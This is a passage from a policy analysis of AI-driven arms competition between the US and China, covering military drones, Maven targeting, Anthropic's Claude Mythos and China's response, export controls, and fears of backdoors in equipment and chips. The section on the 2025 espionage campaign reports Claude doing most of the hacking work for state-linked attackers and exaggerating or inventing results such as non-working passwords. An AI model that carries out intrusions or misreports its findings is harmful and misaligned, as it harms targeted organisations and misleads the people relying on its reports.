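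The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later absorbed Replicator. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created another office to manage uncrewed systems in July 2026. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to unite the armed forces' drone programmes under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and cited lessons from Ukraine. The Pentagon had also been struggling to buy cheap drones in large numbers.

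The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet fully established. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

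The stated reasons suggest that the command continues a reorganisation already under way, prompted mainly by the war in Ukraine. China is one concern among several. MeriTalk quotes a budget document that justifies drone spending by the threat from "near-peer competitors, rogue states, and non-state actors". Industry is also involved in the planning. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, attended Hegseth's speech as a special guest and will help lead a new Pentagon study of future warfare.

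This may not reassure Beijing, because Chinese planners have to consider what a large force of American drones could do near Taiwan, whatever lesson inspired it. The budget book also lists deterring China among the Pentagon's main aims, though through "strength, not confrontation". If China builds more drones in response, American officials could take that as proof that the command was needed.

### Russia and Ukraine: adaptation in months

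The war in Ukraine has produced much clearer cases of action and reaction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes the war as a laboratory in which both sides develop drones, jamming and automated targeting under fire. The war has cut development times from years to months.

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot. As Russia and Ukraine used more of them, both armies jammed more of the radio signals. One solution was software that keeps the target in view after the link breaks, so the drone can finish its attack alone. By December 2023 analysts had found Nvidia computing modules in Russia's Lancet drones, which use them to recognise targets in the last part of the flight.

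Another way to avoid radio jamming was to control drones through a cable. In 2024 Russia began to use drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, and Ukraine soon built its own. Ukraine also responded to Russia's long-range attack drones, which are based on the Iranian Shahed, by developing cheap drones that chase and destroy them, because a conventional air-defence missile can cost far more than the drone it shoots down.

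Ukraine also automated some work because it had too few people to watch drone video, and it would have wanted to do so even without Russian jamming. Its Avengers system scans the footage for Russian equipment, and by September 2024 it was flagging about 12,000 targets a week. The early Maven dealt with a similar shortage.

Russia invaded Ukraine and the two armies are fighting, so neither side is mistaking defensive steps for aggression. The war shows how quickly rivals can match each other's AI weapons, but not that the weapons created the hostility. In peacetime, armies get less reliable information about what works, so they are likely to adapt more slowly and misjudge each other more often.

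The lessons have spread well beyond the two armies. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield knowledge and parts. By one estimate, four-fifths of the key electronic parts in Russian drones come from China. Up to 12,000 North Koreans are to work in a drone factory in Russia under an agreement between the two countries. Weapons for the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon draw on lessons from Iranian designs used in Ukraine.

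American officials have learned from the same war. In DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Whitney says that drones now change within weeks, and he points to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and at scale. Much American spending is therefore a response to what the war in Ukraine has shown, not to a particular purchase by Beijing. This falls between an arms race and parallel modernisation. China and the United States can watch the same war and buy similar weapons without reacting to each other, but each then has to worry about what the other has bought.

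In the war in Ukraine, attack may also have become harder in some respects. Cheap drones and constant observation mean that massed assaults by armoured vehicles now bring extremely heavy losses. By Jervis's reasoning, an advantage for defence should slow an arms race. However, the same drones can be used to attack or defend, so a neighbour cannot easily tell which purpose a stock of them is meant for.

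### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven had grown from a video-sorting project into a targeting system by the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines information from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. According to *Newsweek*'s November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

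Trump announced his decision to seek $1.5 trillion on 7 January, seven weeks before the war began, so the budget surge cannot have started as a response to it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes him citing "very troubled and dangerous times", with no mention of AI.

The war may still have shaped how the Pentagon wanted to spend the money. In April the Associated Press reported in *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) that the request raised spending on drones and air defences of the kinds used in the war. The Senate Appropriations Committee, by contrast, said American operations in 2026 had exposed how few munitions the country had in stock. The request includes $52.9 billion for critical munitions but only $2.3 billion for Maven, the system that made the war look new, and a related network for directing fire.

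Foreign purchases are harder to connect to the war. NATO bought a version of Maven in spring 2025, almost a year before the fighting began, so allies already wanted such software. Armies also usually need more than nine months to sign contracts based on what they learn from a war. A rival's targeting programme that began or grew after February 2026 would be convincing evidence of a response if internal documents cited Maven's speed in Iran. A public speech about American AI would be weaker evidence, since the speaker might have wanted the funding before the war.

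A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children and may influence how a rival views Maven. *Newsweek* cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

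A foreign general might conclude from the war that American forces can find and hit targets faster than any defender can move them, and decide to automate in order to survive. A general who blamed AI for Minab might fear that an American system could start a war by mistake. Either belief would make American forces look more dangerous, even if software later proved to have had little to do with the strike. A rival can act on an inaccurate report before anyone corrects it, as with the early intelligence on German shipbuilding.

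### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace also examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 to see which ones became wars. Of the 28 disputes that involved an arms race by his measure, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of states in the two world wars as a separate case, so a few large wars supplied many of his examples. The political scientist Paul Diehl used different rules for counting wars and measuring build-ups, and found a much weaker connection. It is also unclear whether build-ups cause wars, because states that expect to fight tend to arm first.

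A 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that arms races are associated with a markedly higher chance of war when the states are already long-standing rivals. That is a reason for concern about China and the United States. But the finding is a correlation, and a hostile relationship may cause both the arms race and the war.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, asks whether arming suits a state's circumstances. A build-up can be a sensible response to an aggressor, and can prevent a war by making an attack look hopeless. Arming is a mistake when it provokes a rival that could have been reassured, or leaves both sides poorer and no safer. Glaser's question is close to the one that divides the spiral and deterrence models, so counting weapons cannot settle it.

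A race based on a mistaken fear can also leave weapons behind after the fear has gone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the scientists who pushed for the American bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. According to the article, the scientists were still right to start, given what they knew. The American project cost 0.4% of national income in 1944, and the Soviet Union used secrets from it to build its own bomb sooner.

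AI could also raise the risk of war more directly, by tempting leaders to strike first, as in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, or leaving them too little time to understand a crisis before they escalate. Kempkey and colleagues think wars such as Ukraine's are almost certain to speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely, calling the added risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". That seems a fair reading of the research, which mostly concerns ships, armies and nuclear weapons rather than AI.

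### Secret programmes and civilian AI

The figures above cover only what governments choose to publish. The American request includes $2.4 billion for a programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The Pentagon keeps all further details secret. Publishing only this much may be the worst option for trust, because rivals learn that something important exists but not whether it threatens them. China publishes even less, so American analysts have to guess at both the programmes and their cost.

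Even public budget categories can mislead. The Pentagon wants to fund the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group mostly with research money, which Whitney says it can also use to buy equipment in small lots. Analysts who read research spending as a sign of distant plans would therefore miss drones already on their way to soldiers. Counting the entire request as weapons would also be wrong, since some of it may never reach a contract.

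Civilian AI is a larger gap. Private companies pay for most AI development, and Scharre left out their investment because most of it does not go into weapons. But the Pentagon now gives its whole workforce access to commercial frontier models through GenAI.mil, though it has quarrelled with Anthropic, a leading developer. Since 2017, China's State Council has also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results. Buying a commercial model costs a tiny fraction of what the company spent building it. Either military could therefore gain a major capability from a civilian product with almost no change in its budget.

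Including all civilian AI would create the opposite error, because it would count a company's customer-service software as part of an arms race. The important measure is how quickly an army can put a civilian model to military use, and no budget records that. Demonstrations may also mislead outsiders. The Bulletin article reports AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a state could easily fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. A government that distrusts the published figures may base its plans on rumours and staged tests, which are even less reliable.

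## Claude Mythos and the Chinese response: a case from 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on its own website, and a Chinese company presented a rival product eleven weeks later. These dates are unusually clear, since a military programme often becomes public only as a line in a budget. Some of the people involved also gave their reasons in public. This one case can show that a link in the feedback loop is possible, or that it failed to appear when the theory predicts it, but not how common the loop is or what China would have done without Mythos.

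### The espionage campaign of 2025

China and the United States had accused each other of hacking critical infrastructure for years before AI entered the dispute. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful, including large technology companies and government agencies.

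People chose the targets, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the authorities.

Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so its report is good evidence that the campaign happened. The report is weaker evidence of who ordered the campaign, because Anthropic did not explain how it traced the group to the Chinese state. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations. If Anthropic is right, Chinese state hackers were using American AI for attacks almost seven months before Mythos appeared, so the hostility predates Mythos.

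### Mythos Preview and who could use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at writing code and reasoning about it.

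Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. In June the company added about 150 organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

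To an American reader this looks like restraint, since Anthropic gave up sales to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers. A Chinese official could read the same announcement as evidence that Anthropic wants to keep China behind. In disclosing the capability, Anthropic listed China first among the countries whose state-sponsored hackers threatened infrastructure, and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI.

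Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not establish what the agency was doing with it. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for weaknesses. But the NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American networks, and the model could help with either job. Even a Chinese analyst who knew that the NSA had Mythos would therefore not know whether to be alarmed. This is an almost pure case of the problem Jervis described, in which offensive and defensive forces look alike.

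The report also shows that Anthropic and the American military were not following a common plan. In February the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. Whether the dispute reassured anyone in Beijing is unknown.

### The export order and the Five Eyes warning

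In June the US government restricted two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News reports often mentioned only Fable 5, saying that the government had suspended exports of a less powerful version of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

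The events of that month came in this order:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either one, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.
- **22 June:** The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about frontier AI.
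- **24 June:** The Chinese company 360 presented its answer to Mythos.
- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it, and called the affair a "misunderstanding". The administration's explanation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), was that Amazon had raised concerns that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken this seriously. Anthropic replied that Amazon's method exposed only routine abilities. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including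 Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, a Chinese model already had the abilities that Amazon's method exposed, so keeping Fable 5 from China on these grounds denied it nothing new.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach someone the government has not approved. He used the same phrase in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A fear of Chinese access would fit this wording, but the order also shut out allies, and a warning from an American company had prompted it, so it was not a response to anything China had built. The government was also tightening control over new models generally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model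 to vetted partners.

The order may have looked different from abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. For nearly three weeks, the US government treated access to a finished AI model as something to license, like an advanced chip, and Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the restrictions again. Whatever Amazon's part in the order, it gave a new example to anyone in Beijing who already saw American technology policy as containment.

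The Five Eyes warning came ten days after the order, so it cannot have prompted the order. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies' leaders expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advise organisations to repair flaws faster, replace old systems and rehearse for break-ins. They mention "adversaries" but name no rival state or AI company, and CyberScoop notes that they cite no secret intelligence for their forecast. The statement is good evidence that Western agencies expected these abilities to spread soon, but it provides little evidence about whether they feared a particular Chinese programme.

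### 360 and "one-way transparency"

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, presented two tools at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing. He called the first, Tulongfeng, "China's version of Mythos" because it searches for software flaws automatically. The second, Yitianzhen, automates defence. He argued that China faces "one-way transparency" if American organisations can use such models to scan Chinese software and critical systems and Chinese companies have nothing comparable (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

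Zhou also compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon. According to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026), he called Project Glasswing an "astute" move by the United States and complained that it left China out. He argued that a Chinese equivalent would provide "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", similar to the deterrence between nuclear states.

This is close to the reasoning in Kydd's game when a breakthrough raises the loss from being exploited. Zhou's main point was that China was exposed, and that the weapon "cannot be held only by others". His argument would hold even if American intentions had not changed since March. He also acknowledged the other half of the security dilemma, describing AI that finds flaws as useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attack. An American official would therefore have no reason to regard Tulongfeng as purely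 defensive.

The transparency is not entirely one-way, though, because when Glasswing partners fix a flaw in a widely used operating system or browser, Chinese users can install the fix too. The argument is stronger for software that only Chinese organisations use, which Glasswing partners have little reason to fix, and for any flaw that an American intelligence agency finds and keeps secret. Zhou could neither confirm nor rule out that an agency had a collection of such flaws.

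His comparison with nuclear deterrence is less convincing. A state can display a missile without weakening it, but a secret software flaw loses most of its value once the other side learns of it and fixes it. Two states with tools like Mythos would therefore struggle to prove their strength to each other. They might also be tempted to strike first, as in Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

The tools were also less comparable to Mythos than Zhou's slogan suggests. 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability. He said China could not wait for them to catch up, and his company tried to make up for the gap by combining them with its security experts, databases of known flaws and automated tools.

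### Fear, sales or something already under way

The timing and the name leave little doubt that Mythos shaped how 360 presented its product, but it is much less clear that Mythos caused 360 to build it. Eleven weeks is a short time to develop such a system from nothing, and a security company would already have had many of the parts Zhou described. He may have sped up an existing project or given it a more topical name.

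360 also had a reason to make Mythos sound frightening. It sells security products to businesses and government bodies, and Zhou said no other company had made its approach work. He is a member of China's top political advisory body, so his audience probably included officials who could pay for a national effort. His speech is therefore poor evidence of what the Chinese government feared, even if the warning was correct.

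Other evidence suggests the alarm went beyond one company. Chinese state media wrote of Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities". *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes security firms and elite state universities developing AI agents and training specialists in response to the new threat. These institutions may also have wanted money, but 360's interest in sales cannot explain their actions.

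The closest thing to evidence of private fear came in August, when Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that Chinese officials worried the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon. The report supports the second link of the loop, in which a rival judges a capability to be threatening. However, President Xi was due to meet President Trump within weeks, and officials may have let their anxiety become known in the hope of gaining something from it.

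Parallel modernisation also explains part of the response. If the ability to find flaws comes from general skill with code, as Anthropic says of Mythos, any Chinese laboratory that improves its coding models will acquire some of that ability, whether or not it knows about Mythos. A likely example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released by the end of June. Its makers wanted a better general model for many reasons, and skill at finding flaws came with it.

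The remaining explanation is the older cyber rivalry. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions leaked technical documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. The platform may also have been used to train AI to help with such attacks. A state with such a programme would want better tools for finding flaws even if no American company had any.

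Mythos therefore explains the timing of 360's launch and Zhou's argument for it better than it explains why China has AI that finds software flaws. Records of what Chinese ministries bought, and when, could help settle the question.

### What alarmed Americans

There is no known official American reaction to 360's tools. If the loop had continued, officials in Washington would have taken them as proof of hostile intent. Lutnick began to relax the export controls two days after Zhou's speech and withdrew them four days after that. He did so because Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns about safeguards. His decision therefore doesn't show that Washington trusted China, but 360's launch evidently did not stop him.

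GLM-5.2 was the Chinese product that did worry Americans. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that researchers considered it as good as Mythos at detecting flaws, and that this concerned American lawmakers. Z.ai let anyone download the model, and the founder of a security company warned that attackers could run it on their own machines, without safeguards or monitoring by a provider. This is mainly a fear about who might get the model, including criminals, and it would apply equally if a friendly country had released it.

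American suspicion of Chinese motives centred on copying. Mallett mentions reports that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A few days later Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to automate its search for software flaws. Martin writes that the group found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and that two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Both episodes could easily harden American opinion, but neither was the kind of reaction to Mythos that the loop requires. The dispute over distillation was about commercial advantage at least as much as security, and the group Anthropic described may have had no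 government involvement.

### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, discussed the dangers of AI in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the passage that drew attention abroad, in which Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malicious software. He saw a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

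The second model was also a restricted product for defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview on 7 May. Chen warned about what the two models could do, but did not allege that anyone had used either to attack China. The wider evidence is mixed so far. According to Martin, reports of software flaws have reached record levels since June without a matching rise in cyberattacks.

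The article shows that, five months after Mythos was announced, the top of China's security apparatus was naming it as a threat. This is stronger evidence than Zhou's speech because Chen had nothing to sell. But his ministry gains authority when the country feels threatened, and he was writing for publication. His private view of how likely an American attack was remains unknown.

Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen's main concern was political control, and cyberattacks were not the first of the six risks he listed. He feared that "hostile forces" would use fake images, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide the public. He also warned about foreign spies using AI to collect data, and about leading countries using national security as an excuse to restrict technology. A party worried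 about its hold on power would have had most of these fears without Mythos, though the model gave Chen a vivid example for one of them.

Chen's remedy was for China to push ahead. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and calls for self-reliance backed by the resources of the whole nation. He did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations. He may have sincerely thought of them as defensive, which would fit the psychology of the spiral model, or he may have seen no advantage in mentioning them.

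The two countries' accounts also begin at different points. Anthropic started with attacks by China and other states, and presented Mythos as a reason for democracies to stay ahead. Zhou started later, with Mythos itself, and presented Tulongfeng as a way for China to catch up. Each account makes its own side appear to be responding to the other. An outsider who started the story in 2025 would probably favour the deterrence model, while one who started it in April 2026 would probably favour the spiral model.

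In the loop's last step, the rival's response makes restraint harder to defend. Anthropic did release a model of this class, Fable 5, widely after first withholding such a model, but it had stated that goal in April and the release came two weeks before Zhou spoke. In China, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI safety framework the day after Chen's article, and it lists loss of control among the core risks. The framework is only guidance, but it shows that the regulator was still addressing safety despite Chen's warning. The two governments also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI.

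## Surveillance technology and the fear of hidden access

Chen Yixin warned about software that attacks a country's systems from outside. Foreign-made cameras, telephone networks, cars and chips raise a different worry because the buyer installs them willingly and then relies on the seller for updates and repairs. The seller, or a government with power over it, might use a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a device or program that lets an outsider monitor or disable it.

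An honest seller has no good way to prove that its equipment contains no hidden access. The software in a telephone network runs to millions of lines, and a backdoor may take up only a few of them and look like an ordinary programming mistake. An inspection covers only the current version, and the manufacturer can send out a new one at any time. Even if the seller is trustworthy, its government can give it orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and American law lets the government secretly make technology companies hand over foreigners' communications.

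Britain tried harder than most countries to check Huawei's equipment for hidden access. In 2010 Huawei opened and paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British authorities. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could offer only limited assurance about the equipment's security. The staff had found serious defects in Huawei's software, and they could not fully confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. British cyber security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, but an attacker can exploit an accidental defect as easily as a deliberate one.

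### Who buys AI surveillance, and why

Distrust of Chinese equipment grew as the equipment spread. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined. His 2022 update of the Endowment's index, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, raised the count to 97 of 179, but it also covered surveillance based on big data, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition.

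Feldstein also reported that 47 of the 65 countries in a survey of internet freedom had Chinese AI surveillance technology. The survey's own count a year earlier was 18. A more thorough search probably explains much of the jump, since that many governments are unlikely to have bought their first system within a year. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argues that the index misjudges how much more heavily China uses the technology than Western democracies do. It also identifies basic errors in the lists of suppliers, and Feldstein corrected some entries.

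*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, using the sources behind Feldstein's index and a further search of company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

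China exports large amounts of many goods, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots. They estimated how likely any two countries were to trade in each category, allowing for distance and the size of their economies. China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a given country, beyond any lead it had in the other goods. However, most of those exporters sell very little surveillance AI, and China's advantage over the United States is much smaller. Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, again beyond any difference in the other goods. American exports showed no such pattern.

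Chinese sales also followed unrest. When protests and other conflict in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases had not been rising in the two years before the unrest. The margin of error is about as large as the estimate.

This timing suggests that the exports followed local demand more than a Chinese strategy for spreading authoritarian rule. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology. Arms imports from China rose with unrest, as the surveillance deals did, but Chinese investment in construction did not. Governments in trouble may have been buying whatever might help them keep control. But Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing quietly subsidised the exports.

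Chinese policy helps explain why China had so much to sell. In earlier research, Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared facial-recognition companies that won contracts with police forces owning many cameras with companies whose police customers owned few. The first group gained access to more video for training their algorithms and went on to develop substantially more commercial software. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest, and the companies that won their contracts became more likely to export. *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI* (2022) states that the Chinese state's demand for political repression had contributed to innovation at the frontier.

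An American official who sees these sales as a campaign directed from Beijing is therefore probably overestimating Beijing's role. The sales may still do harm. Among autocracies and weak democracies, 1 of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount during periods of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. But these samples are very small, and the heavy buyers may simply have been more determined to hold on to power.

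None of these studies tested for hidden access. Each deal in the data is a purchase of equipment that can be used to watch people in the buyer's own country. Whether Beijing could watch through the same cameras is a separate question, though the two fears often appear together in American debates.

### Huawei, Hikvision and connected cars

The United States acted on the second fear without publishing proof that it was justified. In October 2012 the House intelligence committee urged American companies to avoid the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. The committee complained in its public report that Huawei had not explained its ties to the Chinese state, but it identified no backdoor and kept some of its evidence classified. In August 2018 Australia barred Huawei from its 5G mobile networks, and Congress stopped American government agencies from buying equipment from Huawei or Hikvision. The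 Commerce Department restricted both companies' access to American technology in 2019. Its stated reason for restricting Hikvision was the company's part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, not spying on Americans.

Britain at first decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G network, then reversed the decision in July 2020. New American sanctions, driven by distrust of Huawei, had cut the company off from its usual chip supply, and British officials concluded that they could not vouch for the parts it would have to use instead. They had not found a backdoor between the two decisions.

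The best-known allegation of Chinese spying through a customer's equipment concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union both denied it. Huawei had supplied some of the equipment, but nobody has shown that it took part in any spying.

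The public evidence about Hikvision points to weak security. In 2017 a researcher found that anyone could take control of many of its cameras without a password by adding a short piece of text to a web address. Hikvision issued a fix and denied planting a backdoor. The denial did little to calm the company's critics, because Hikvision's controlling shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned company that flew the drone swarms of 2016 and 2017.

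American fears about China's aims are better supported than the claims about particular products. In 2024 hackers whom American officials linked to the Chinese state broke into the networks of several large American telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Huawei had supplied little or none of the equipment in those networks. The break-in is good evidence that China wants this kind of access and that excluding a Chinese supplier does not prevent it.

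Next came connected cars, which carry cameras, microphones and a satellite receiver and have a permanent link to their manufacturer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain car software with links to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year, and communications hardware with such links, starting with the 2030 model year. It described how an adversary might collect data or interfere with cars remotely, but cited no case of a Chinese carmaker doing so. Hardly any Chinese cars were on American roads, so the rule was a precaution. It also protected American carmakers from cheap competitors, which they would have welcomed regardless of the risk of spying.

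China had already acted on the same fear in 2021, when it restricted the use of Tesla cars by military personnel and staff at some state companies because of what the cameras might record. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy anywhere. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, and Huawei's executives have made much the same one.

An inspection may reveal remote access without settling whether it is a threat. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, drove a Chinese-made Yutong bus into a mine to isolate it from outside signals. Its engineers found that Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network to update and diagnose them, and could in theory stop the bus. They found no sign that Yutong had misused this access, but sabotage would use the same channel as remote maintenance.

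### What Snowden's documents added

China's fear of American products has better evidence behind it than most fears of this kind. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began giving journalists thousands of the agency's secret documents. Some described how the NSA used legal orders to obtain foreigners' emails and other data from American internet companies. Others, published in 2014, described how NSA staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, planted surveillance tools in it and sent it on. A photograph shows them opening a box from the American manufacturer Cisco, which said it had not known about the interceptions.

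The NSA had also broken into Huawei's servers. According to documents that *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported on in March 2014, the agency wanted to find out whether Huawei was working for the Chinese military. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products so that it could spy on countries that bought them, which is what the United States feared China would do.

An older example of a rigged product comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company. The agencies had weakened many of the machines so that they could read the messages. Customers had chosen a supplier in a neutral country, and suspicions about it had circulated for decades before the full story came out.

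These cases make hidden access plausible, but they cannot show that any later product has it. The intercepted boxes are also evidence against the fear that manufacturers willingly help agencies gain access, since an agency with that help would have less need to open packages in transit.

### The summons over Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, so that it could keep selling in China under American export controls. The Trump administration effectively banned those sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. During those months, members of Congress were looking for a way to stop smugglers from taking more powerful chips to China. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who had designed chips, planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster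 said that Nvidia's chips already had much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster joined a bipartisan group behind the House version. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. Eight days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, as Fortune (2025) reported.

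The regulator explained its reasons in a statement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking, and said American experts had revealed that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The lawmakers had made that call, and the claim about the technology resembles what Foster and the experts had told Reuters about tracking. But the regulator treated a claim about what Nvidia could build as grounds for suspecting that it had already done so, and described no backdoor that anyone had found. The summons is unusually direct evidence for the first two links of the feedback loop, because the regulator named the American proposal that alarmed it, or that at least gave it an argument.

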